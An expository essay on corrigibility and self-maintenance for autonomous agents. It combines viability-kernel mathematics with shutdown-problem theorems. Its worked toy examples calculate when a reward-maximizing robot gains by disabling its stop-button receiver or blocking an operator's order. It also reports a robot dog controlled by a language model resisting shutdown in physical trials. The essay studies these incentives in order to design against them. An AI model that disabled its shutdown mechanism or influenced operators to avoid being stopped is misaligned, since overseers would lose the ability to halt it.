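# Bounded self-maintenance and authorized shutdown: what viability theory, ultrastable systems and corrigibility can specify

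## Keeping an agent running and being able to stop it

An agent, which may be a mobile robot or a piece of software, takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. Self-maintenance is what it does to stay able to operate, such as recharging, repairing faults and avoiding damage. Any agent that works for long without an attendant needs self-maintenance. A delivery robot, for example, has to recharge to keep making deliveries. The people responsible for an agent also need to be able to switch it off. An authorized shutdown is one ordered by a person or process entitled to give that order. This excludes breakdowns, shutdowns caused by forged orders, and cases where the agent switches itself off.

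Roboticists often protect a robot's battery with a constraint, a limit the controller may not cross even if crossing it would help the task. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) describes a controller that follows its task as closely as it can while keeping stored energy above a minimum. The tests covered exploration and monitoring, in simulation and on a team of ground robots. *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) recommends the same mathematical form for robot teams that must run for long periods in changing conditions.

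A limit on battery charge doesn't conflict with shutdown, because a robot can be switched off with a full battery. A requirement to "stay operational" does, because a flat battery and a pressed stop button both leave the robot unable to act. A controller built to avoid every such state will also avoid the button if it can. Some existing agents are able to interfere with their own shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog, with orders to patrol a room, acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials after seeing a human press the button.

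The design problem is to specify self-maintenance so that the agent never ranks its own continuation above an authorized shutdown. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits, in the 1970s. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed a theory of self-stabilizing machines as part of mid-twentieth-century cybernetics. Research on corrigibility, the property of cooperating with correction and shutdown by those responsible for the agent, goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015).

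### A robot with a battery and a stop button

A simple robot example makes the problem concrete enough for calculation. The robot occupies one of six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with a charger at cell 0. Its battery holds between 0 and 10 units of charge. In each step it can move to a neighboring cell or work where it is, and either action uses 1 unit. At cell 0 it can instead charge, which adds 3 units up to the maximum of 10. At 0 units the robot is dead, even if it is at the charger. An operator has a remote stop button.

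The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines most of it. A state is a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. In the battery example, the robot's position and charge are enough, which gives 66 possible states. Once the operator can press a stop button, the state must also record whether it has been pressed. An action is one of the choices open to the agent in a state. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which includes the stop button as well as the battery and motors inside the robot's casing.

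A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. For example, if the robot starts at the charger with a full battery, it can move to cell 3 (7 units left), work for three steps (4 left), go back (1 left) and charge for three steps to refill the battery. This circuit takes twelve steps, and the robot can repeat it forever. If it worked for a fourth step, it would reach the charger with 0 units.

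In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the agent receives after a step, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Utility, a more general notion from decision theory, is a number attached to a whole outcome or trajectory. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

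Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. It also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Whether recharging maximizes reward can also depend on the discount factor, so rewarding work does not guarantee self-maintenance. Suppose the only reward is 1 for each step of work at cell 3. The robot can repeat the twelve-step circuit, which includes three steps of work, or drive to cell 3 and work until its battery is flat, which gives seven steps of work in total. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 25.4 for repeating the circuit endlessly and 6.6 for the one-way trip, so a robot that maximizes its reward returns to charge. At γ = 0.9, the returns are about 2.8 and 3.8, so the same robot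 runs its battery flat.

An explicit penalty for running flat does not always stop an agent from risking it. The chapter describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans and distinguishes only two charge levels, high and low. If its battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue it, and the robot receives a reward of −3. But if a search on low battery ends safely with probability β and then earns r, its expected immediate reward is βr − 3(1−β), which is positive whenever β is high enough. The rescue also returns the robot with a full battery. A constraint would forbid the risky search whatever its expected reward. The only shutdown in the textbook example is an accident with a negative reward. If a designer scored the operator's stop the same way, the robot would have a reason to avoid the operator.

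### Four requirements

The operator has four requirements for the robot. None follows from the other three, because a robot can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

- The maintenance requirement: the agent keeps itself operational while no authorized shutdown order has come. A robot that would stop on any order, but lets its battery run flat at cell 4, fails it.
- The stopping requirement: the agent stops when an authorized shutdown order comes. A robot with no preference either way, which picks at random between stopping and working on, fails it.
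- The non-influence requirement: the agent does not act to make the shutdown order less or more likely, or to stop it arriving. A robot that bumps into the operator's ankles until the operator presses the button, and then promptly stops, fails it.
- The ranking requirement: the agent never ranks its own continuation above an authorized shutdown. A robot that would rather go on, but has a hardware switch in its power line that it cannot reach, fails it.

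The robot with the unreachable switch does stop, but Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist and cannot, because a sufficiently clever agent may find a way round barriers that looked solid to their builders. They would rather have an agent that never develops an incentive to resist. They also point out that it is straightforward to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. Difficulties begin when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it. A robot that can only move, work and charge meets the non-influence requirement because it has no alternative, at least while its position does not affect the radio signal or the operator's thinking.

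Researchers disagree about the words "or more likely". The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), who discusses this formulation alongside several others in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues worry, by contrast, that an agent that gains by being shut down may deliberately cause harm so that someone presses the button.

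The two sides seem to have different acts in mind. A robot that reports a crack in its battery casing and a robot that rams the furniture to get itself switched off both make a shutdown more likely, but the operator wants only the report. The two acts have different purposes, which is why the requirement concerns acting *to* change the chance of an order. Soares and colleagues grant a similar point about acts that make a shutdown less likely. An agent may take extra care that a helper program it has built also obeys shutdown orders. This may reassure the programmers and keep them from pressing the button, but it isn't manipulation. A formal test based only on the probability of the order will therefore rule out some innocent acts.

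The non-influence requirement also fails to cover omissions. It rules out a robot that unplugs the radio receiver for its stop signal, but not one that lets the receiver corrode, because the second robot has taken no action. The list of corrigible behaviors in Soares and colleagues covers this case by saying that the agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage. A self-maintaining robot would therefore have to maintain the receiver, even though the receiver does nothing to keep the robot running.

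All four requirements depend on whether the shutdown is authorized, and facts about the robot's machinery cannot determine who has the authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) therefore treats stopping as an institutional practice. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but Perez complains that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. Of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed, seven contain binding stopping requirements.

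Even a simple stop button, like the red one beside an escalator, can fail in two ways. Because anyone present may press it, someone might do so without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders. People may also fail to press it when they should. At a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later. The four requirements constrain the agent but not the operator, so a robot could meet all of them and still do damage while people stood by. In the robot example, only the operator holds the remote, and every press is an authorized shutdown.

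### Three senses of self-preservation

People describe quite different machines as self-preserving. An agent may value survival for its own sake, or only as a means to something else, which is instrumental self-preservation. Or it may value nothing, and preserve itself because controllers that behaved otherwise no longer exist.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) defines two types of agents that value survival. A Type A agent maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ·alive(t), where alive(t) is 1 if the agent still exists at step t and 0 otherwise. A Type B agent maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ·r(t), where r(t) is some other reward, and it values survival only because it must exist to collect that reward. Many different rewards make survival useful in this way, a pattern called instrumental convergence.

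In the small robot's ordinary operation, the two objectives are easy to tell apart. A Type A robot has no reason ever to leave the charger, while a patient Type B robot goes out to cell 3 and comes back. But if a shutdown ends all further reward, both types lose by it, and either would use some charge to block the stop signal if it could. Altman holds that in most environments the two types can behave so similarly that an outside observer cannot reliably tell them apart.

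As a remedy, Altman proposes a statistical measure computed from an encoding of each agent's trajectories. It classified every agent correctly in a first evaluation on small grid worlds, where the experimenter knew the objectives beforehand. However, it wrongly flagged 40 percent of a set of control agents with highly random behavior, and it was only partly robust to deliberate mimicry. It also cannot distinguish two agents with identical records, because its input is still a record of what happened in each run.

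*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an experiment on behavior shaped by selection alone. A controller, which is a program with twenty adjustable numbers, moves a simulated body about a dish that contains a patch of food. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near the food. When its time runs out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller from the population takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward, a goal or information about how much time it has left.

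Controllers that keep the body near food still spread. When the controllers had to use their senses, the share of time spent near the food rose from 3.4 percent to between 68 and 86 percent across three runs. A controller that pushed constantly in the best direction, without sensing, reached 40.5 percent. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1 percent, while those that still produced altered copies found a new way to steer and recovered.

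Shkolnikov says the results do not establish self-preservation by any individual controller, although from outside the system looks like a creature looking after itself. The population adapts, and the only thing resembling an objective is the selection pressure on it. The ranking requirement barely constrains such a system, because a controller that ranks nothing meets it trivially. The stopping and non-influence requirements still apply, since they concern what the system does. They are also at risk, because if a stop button ended lineages, selection would favor any controllers that happened to avoid it, as with any other hazard in the dish. More generally, behavior that respects a constraint can die out when breaking the constraint improves persistence, a danger Shkolnikov lists as implied by the experiment but untested.

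## Why ordinary goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI system will try to protect itself from harm, whatever its designers built it to do. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to keep itself from being turned off, even if its goal mentions neither survival nor the person at the switch. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro pointed out that a utility function about chess does not penalize killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the machine.

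In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of these means for any agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge, and we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most have reason to file them.

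If an agent's goal concerns only the present moment, the argument gives it no reason to survive. The argument is also weaker for software. Bostrom notes that a program that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something with the same goal carries on. A delivery robot that expects an identical robot to take over its round has little reason to avoid being switched off. It has much more reason if the operator plans to replace it with a robot that has a different goal, or not to replace it at all.

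### The small robot's incentive in numbers

If we ignore the battery, the small robot can work at every step for a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.95. At the end of each step, the operator presses the stop button with probability 0.1, and a press ends all further reward. Instead of working, the robot can spend a step disabling its receiver, which earns nothing but blocks any press at the end of that step or later.

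If the robot leaves the receiver alone, its expected discounted reward V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × V

because it earns 1 now and has a 0.9 chance of still running at the next step. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9. If it disables the receiver, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore disables the receiver. It also does so at once, since working for one step first and disabling afterwards is worth only about 17.2.

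The choice depends on how patient the robot is and on how likely a press is:

| Discount factor | Chance of a press per step | Leave the receiver alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 99 |
| 0.70 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 19.6 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

When the chance of a press is 0.1, the robot expects more reward from disabling the button at any discount factor above about 0.76. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is true whenever the chance of a press exceeds 1 in 361. If presses are rarer than that, the robot has no reason to disable the button. The incentive is greatest when a press is certain to come at the end of the current step, which is also when the operator most needs the button to work. Multiplying the reward by a thousand would not change any of these choices.

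### Counting reward functions

A calculation for one reward function can't establish that the incentive is common. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove that it holds for most reward functions in a fixed environment with finitely many states. Starting from any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states and count how many of these permutations make a given action optimal. "Most" means that at least as many permutations favor that action as favor the alternative.

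Suppose the small robot can stay indefinitely in any of its six cells or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, and each of these seven states has a different reward. A robot that maximizes its average reward over an endless run will settle in the state with the highest reward, because the rewards it collects on the way don't affect the average. Shutdown has the highest reward in one seventh of the possible ways to assign the seven rewards to the states, so in the other six sevenths the robot does better by avoiding shutdown.

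Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers many more environments. Agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular state, provided there are other states where they could stay. They may still pass through an ordinary state on the way to another. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up elsewhere.

Another of their results holds for every discount factor, but under conditions they describe as hard to satisfy. The futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of those open after the other, with the states relabeled. The agent must also have no other way of reaching either group of states. Under these conditions, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most permutations.

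The "power" in the paper's title is a measure of how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R, and V\* is the value of the best policy for each R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay, or leave for one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. But an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only one third.

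*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that at least three quarters of permutations favor avoiding shutdown in a toy environment where the agent can settle in three states other than shutdown. The earlier guarantee was one half. The paper also extends the approach beyond optimal policies to decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their goal.

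Turner and colleagues state the main limits of their original theorems. The theorems assume that the agent observes the whole state and acts optimally, but in real tasks some of the state is usually hidden, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also give every permutation equal weight, which ignores designers' efforts to choose good rewards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the small robot had a hundred parked states, parking would be optimal in 100 of every 106 permutations. If most agents really would go to Dreamland, designers could make them safe by offering it. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the parked states as much the same as being off,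 the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument loses its force too. Thorstad adds that an agent maximizes its own rewards, not permutations of them, so it shuts down if its rewards favor shutdown, however many permutations would have favored something else.

The objection seems right about the six sevenths. That fraction depends on how finely a modeler divides up the states, and nobody chooses a robot's goal by shuffling rewards among states. But the comparison of 6.9 with 19 doesn't depend on the number of states, because the designer has fixed the reward so that only work earns it, and a hundred parked states with no reward are worth no more than one.

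The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes that an agent's desires are randomly selected, and finds that instrumental rationality still biases the agent toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its current desires. Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. Thorstad reports that Gallow denies this need lead an agent to disempower humanity, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. These biases still seem to count against shutdown, because a stopped robot has no later choices and disabling the receiver removes a source of chance. But a bias across random desires is not enough to predict what any particular robot will do.

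### Goals learned in training

An agent may also fail to learn the goal its trainers rewarded. Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this argument as a reason for caution in applying the theorems to trained systems. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the theorems to trained systems by asking which goals are consistent with an agent's behavior in training.

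Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent that learns to reach the end does as well as one that learns to reach the coin. When someone moves the coin, the first agent runs past it. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of reward functions that fit the training behavior the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function in it.

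The agent then faces a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down. The others lead to more unfamiliar states, some of them recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. No reward is negative, and the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. The proof works by swapping two rewards.

Suppose the small robot is in a new building and has a learned goal that gives 30 for shutdown and 1 for each step in cell 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying in cell 3 forever is worth 20, so the robot does better by shutting down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and staying in cell 3 is worth 30 × 20 = 600, so the robot avoids shutdown. Swapping the rewards has this effect whenever shutdown was originally optimal and the discounted number of visits to the recurrent state is more than 1. Under those conditions, shutdown must originally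 have had the larger reward, and after the swap the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. Since the robot saw neither state in training, the swapped goal fits its training just as well as the original.

If there are n recurrent states to swap with, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it, and no two goals that favor shutdown share a counterpart. So at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is again six sevenths for a new building with six cells. As the discount factor approaches 1, more of the reachable recurrent states qualify for a swap.

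Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that it cannot reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation. Thorstad concentrates on their assumption that every goal compatible with the agent's training is equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake might steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Having these other options does not make walking away unlikely, because the person has learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Today's AI systems also learn features that carry over to new cases, so a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a robot that has learned to obey stop orders in one building may well obey them in another.

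This is a good reason not to treat n/(n + 1) as a forecast. But flawless behavior in training still doesn't rule out a goal that favors avoiding shutdown elsewhere. How often agents learn such goals depends on how they generalize, which the model leaves out. Thorstad is sympathetic to a practical version of the worry, that current training may contain too few shutdown requests for agents to learn from.

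### Preventing, leaving and causing a press

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a result that involves no random choice of goals. The agent faces a choice of three actions. If it chooses Leave, the operator presses the button with probability g. Prevent lowers the probability to f, and Cause, which Thorstad calls Press, raises it to h. The actions affect nothing else. The theorem has six conditions, stated in terms of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to trajectories:

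- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses the prediction to evaluate its actions now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
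- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: shifting probability between two lotteries that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Any agent that satisfies all six will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and Cause if it has the opposite preference. To see why, suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, and let u be the utility of continuing to run, with shutdown counted as 0. Prevent is then worth (1 − f)u, Leave (1 − g)u and Cause (1 − h)u. Prevent is best if u is positive and Cause is best if u is negative, so a robot that loses 1 for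 every step it runs would try to get the button pressed. Thornley's proof also covers agents without a utility function.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack one. Suppose an agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short life to 2 in a long one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. The second theorem assumes Completeness, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's later work explores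 agents that violate this condition.

The first theorem assumes that an agent loses nothing by preventing a press, whereas the small robot has to give up a step's reward. Thornley's third theorem covers agents that must give something up. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Given some further conditions, including Completeness, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more. With a discount factor of 0.95, the small robot would gain from disabling its receiver even if that took seven steps without reward and the button worked until the last of them. At 0.8, it would give up one step's reward but not two.

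The natural solution is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, an aversion that violates the third condition on the list. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of, and still mislead the operator or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak. For the small robot, a penalty for disabling the receiver works only if it is larger than the gain, which is 19 − 6.9, or about 12.1. A penalty of 15 would be enough, but not if someone gave the robot work with a reward of 2 per step, which would double the gain to 24.2. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is about 90 even with the original reward.

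Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes the agent before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog with something in its mouth may prefer to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefer to drop it. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on could end badly. The same idea underlies the off-switch game, a model of when a robot should defer to a person. The request also changes the trajectories the agent is comparing. An agent that respects people's wishes is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it no longer satisfies the third condition.

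Both parts of this reply depend on the agent giving some weight to what people want. The small robot's reward gives no weight to that. From a request to stop, the robot learns nothing new about the reward for work, but it does learn that a press is coming. In the last row of the table, where a press is certain, the robot gets 18 instead of 12.1 by disabling the receiver. Thorstad is right that an argument for catastrophe has to show why advanced agents would be so unconcerned with human wishes. A simple machine, though, has no concern for them unless someone builds it in.

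An agent with the right conditional preference, to stop if ordered, could still try to prevent the order. A dog that always drops things on request may likewise learn to stay out of earshot. A robot that stops whenever an order arrives meets the stopping requirement, but its general preference for continuing to run gives it a reason to keep orders from arriving, which would violate the non-influence requirement. To meet both requirements, it would have to respect the operator's wishes when it could block an order as well as when it receives one.

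### Avoiding shutdown without causing catastrophe

Thorstad mainly objects to using these arguments to show that AI threatens human extinction or something comparably bad. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Survival or money may help with a wide range of goals, but it does not follow that agents will pursue them at the expense of everything else, because an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

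An argument that agents will cause a catastrophe must also show that they would resist shutdown when their own actions are about to cause one. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals would have reason to accept shutdown in those cases. Existing experiments on language models don't settle whether agents would resist in such cases, because the main one involved mathematics problems and no significant harm.

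These objections show that the theorems fall far short of predicting disaster, but they are much less help in specifying a safe robot. A robot that disables its receiver to deliver more parcels fails the ranking requirement, even if the worst result is too many deliveries. Adding a second goal, such as pleasing the operator, has the same flaw as the penalty for tampering. If the goal's weight is finite, good enough work will outweigh it, and the ranking requirement allows no exceptions.

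Leaving survival out of the goal does not meet this requirement either. The robot that receives a reward of 1 per step of work gets no reward for survival itself, yet continuing undisturbed has a value of 20 and stopping has a value of 0.

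## The viability kernel: computing which states can be survived

In viability theory, the designer specifies the limits a system must stay within, then calculates the states from which it can do so. This method doesn't use the reward that gave the small robot a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Limits, actions and the kernel

In discrete time, a controlled system has a state x, a set U(x) of available actions, and a rule φ that gives the next state φ(x, u) for each action u. The designer also chooses a constraint set K, which contains the states in which the system counts as operational. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines the viability kernel of K as the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays in K forever. (Aubin's full definition also allows for a target, a set of states that ends the duty to stay in K, but the basic kernel has none.)

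A state can be in K but not in the kernel. For example, a car one meter from a wall at highway speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering will prevent the crash.

The regulation map lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that keep the system in the kernel:

R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : φ(x, u) ∈ Viab(K)}

A system that starts in the kernel, Viab(K), and always takes an action listed by the regulation map stays in K forever. Aubin also proves that the regulation map is the most permissive rule with this property. Any action missing from the list would take the system out of the kernel, and after that no choice of actions could keep it in K indefinitely.

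### The small robot's 45 survivable states

For the small robot, let K be the set of states with at least 1 unit of charge. With six cells and ten levels of charge, K has 60 states. The mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre devised an algorithm for finding the kernel of such a system. It starts with a list of all the states in K and deletes those from which no action leads to a state on the list. It repeats this with the shorter list until a round deletes nothing.

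The first round deletes the five states in which the robot has 1 unit of charge and is away from the charger, because any action would leave it with 0. At cell 0 with 1 unit, the robot can charge, so that state stays. The second round deletes the states with 2 units at cells 2 to 5, because from these the robot can only reach states that the first round deleted. From cell 1 with 2 units, it can reach the charger with 1 unit left, so that state stays too. The third round deletes 3 units at cells 3 to 5, the fourth deletes 4 units at cells 4 and 5, and the fifth deletes 5 units at cell 5. The sixth round deletes nothing.

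The algorithm removes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 states and leaves the 45 in which the robot's charge is greater than its distance from the charger.

A simulation could not establish this because, as Aubin points out, a computer can follow a trajectory for only a finite number of steps, and a system that has stayed in K so far may still leave it later. The algorithm can stop after six rounds because every state on the final list has an action that leads to another state on the list, so the robot can always continue.

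The regulation map depends on how much the robot's charge exceeds its distance from the charger:

| Charge minus distance | Actions the map allows | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go toward the charger, or charge if already there | 6 |
| 2 | The same, or work | 6 |
| 3 or more | Any action | 33 |

A controller that checked only whether the next step would bring the charge to 0 would let the robot work at cell 3 until it had 1 unit left, which is far too late to return and recharge. A fixed rule such as "go back and recharge at 6 units" would keep the robot from running out of charge, but it would send the robot back from cell 3 after one step of work, when the regulation map allows three.

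### The tangent condition in continuous time

A real battery drains continuously. In continuous time, each control u gives the system a velocity f(x, u) instead of a next state. If F(x) is the set of velocities for all the controls available at x, the system obeys

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t))

This is a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation except that the state determines a set of possible velocities instead of a single one.

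Over a short time h, the control u takes the system from x to roughly x + h·f(x, u). This point is in K exactly when f(x, u) belongs to the set (K − x)/h, which consists of the displacements from x to points of K, divided by h. As h approaches 0, these sets lead to the tangent cone T_K(x), also called the contingent cone. A velocity v belongs to it if

lim inf d(x + hv, K)/h = 0 as h → 0 from above

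where d is the distance from a point to K. In other words, there are arbitrarily short times h over which a system moving at velocity v strays from K by a negligible distance compared with h. In the interior of K, every velocity meets this condition, because a short enough movement can't reach the boundary. On a smooth part of the boundary, velocities that point inward or along the boundary meet it, and those that point outward do not.

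The viability theorem, which Aubin (1991) proves in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, rests on three main assumptions. First, F is upper semicontinuous, meaning that a small change in x never brings in velocities far from those in F(x). Second, each set F(x) is compact and convex. Third, K is locally compact, as every closed set in a finite-dimensional space is. Then the system can stay in K for at least a short time from every starting state in K if and only if

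F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K

At every point on the boundary of K, the system must have at least one velocity that does not point out of K. If this condition holds, K is closed and the velocities are bounded, the system can stay in K forever. If K fails the condition, the viability kernel is the largest closed subset of K that satisfies it at its own boundary.

Suppose a continuous version of the small robot uses 1 unit of charge per unit of time when away from the charger, and can drive at any speed up to one cell per unit of time. At cell 3 with exactly 1 unit, its charge falls whatever it does, so every available velocity points out of K. The kernel is the region where the charge is at least the distance plus 1. On the edge of that region, the robot must drive to the charger at full speed, which reduces its distance as fast as its charge falls and so takes it along the edge.

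Aubin shows by an example that the theorem needs convexity. A system on the interval from −1 to 1 must move left at speed 1 when it is to the right of 0, and right at speed 1 when it is to the left. At 0 it may do either. The interval satisfies the tangent condition, but no solution starts from 0, because the system cannot stay there and any movement takes it to a place where it must move back. If the system may take any velocity between −1 and 1 at 0, the set of velocities there is convex and the system can stay there.

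In discrete time, any sequence of choices from the regulation map keeps the system in the kernel, but Aubin warns that this is not always true in continuous time.

### Careless control and disturbances

A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one course of action keeps the system in K. It belongs to the invariance kernel only if every course of action does so. The small robot's invariance kernel is empty, because from any state it could keep working until its battery ran out. But if a controller restricts the robot to actions in the regulation map, all 45 states become invariant. A state in the viability kernel is therefore one from which the robot can stay in K, but whether it does depends on the controller's choices.

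Some changes are outside the controller's control. Aubin defines a "guaranteed" kernel for such cases, also called the discriminating kernel, which contains the states from which some control keeps the system in K whatever disturbances occur.

Suppose each of the small robot's moves costs either 1 or 2 units, depending on the floor, and the robot can't tell which in advance. Work still costs 1. The trip back to the charger may then cost twice the distance, which raises the least charge the robot needs:

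| Cell | Charge needed if moves cost 1 | Charge needed if moves may cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | More than the battery holds |

The discriminating kernel has 30 states, compared with 45 in the viability kernel. The operator loses more than these counts indicate, because a robot that moves only when its survival is guaranteed would never go from the charger to cell 3 to work. Even if it leaves the charger with a full battery and its first two moves use only 1 unit each, it reaches cell 2 with 8 units, and the next move could leave it at cell 3 with 6, one fewer than it needs. The calculation does not include how often a move uses 2 units, so an operator who knew that this was rare might prefer to accept some risk.

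### Changing course only when necessary

The regulation map often allows several actions, so a controller needs a way to choose among them. Aubin (1993), in *Anti-Pollution Tax Policy*, proposes the inertia principle, which keeps controls constant as long as viability is not at stake. When a control has to change, it can do so as slowly as viability permits. Aubin calls the resulting trajectories "heavy", a term that goes back at least to Aubin and Frankowska's *Heavy viable trajectories of controlled systems* (1985).

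Aubin's example is a factory whose output must be high enough to meet basic needs but low enough to limit pollution. A tax slows the growth of output. Between the two limits, the regulation map allows any tax. At the upper limit, the tax must be high enough to stop further growth. Under the inertia principle, the tax stays the same until output reaches the limit and then has to jump. Aubin uses this partly to explain why real pollution taxes tend to rise abruptly and at the last moment, and calls the need for sudden changes a danger of the principle.

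If the tax can rise only at a limited rate, it cannot jump, and the original regulation map is no longer valid. The state must then include the current tax as well as output. Aubin calculates a curve of warning points in these two variables. Once output and tax reach this curve, the tax must start rising at the maximum rate, even though output is still below its limit.

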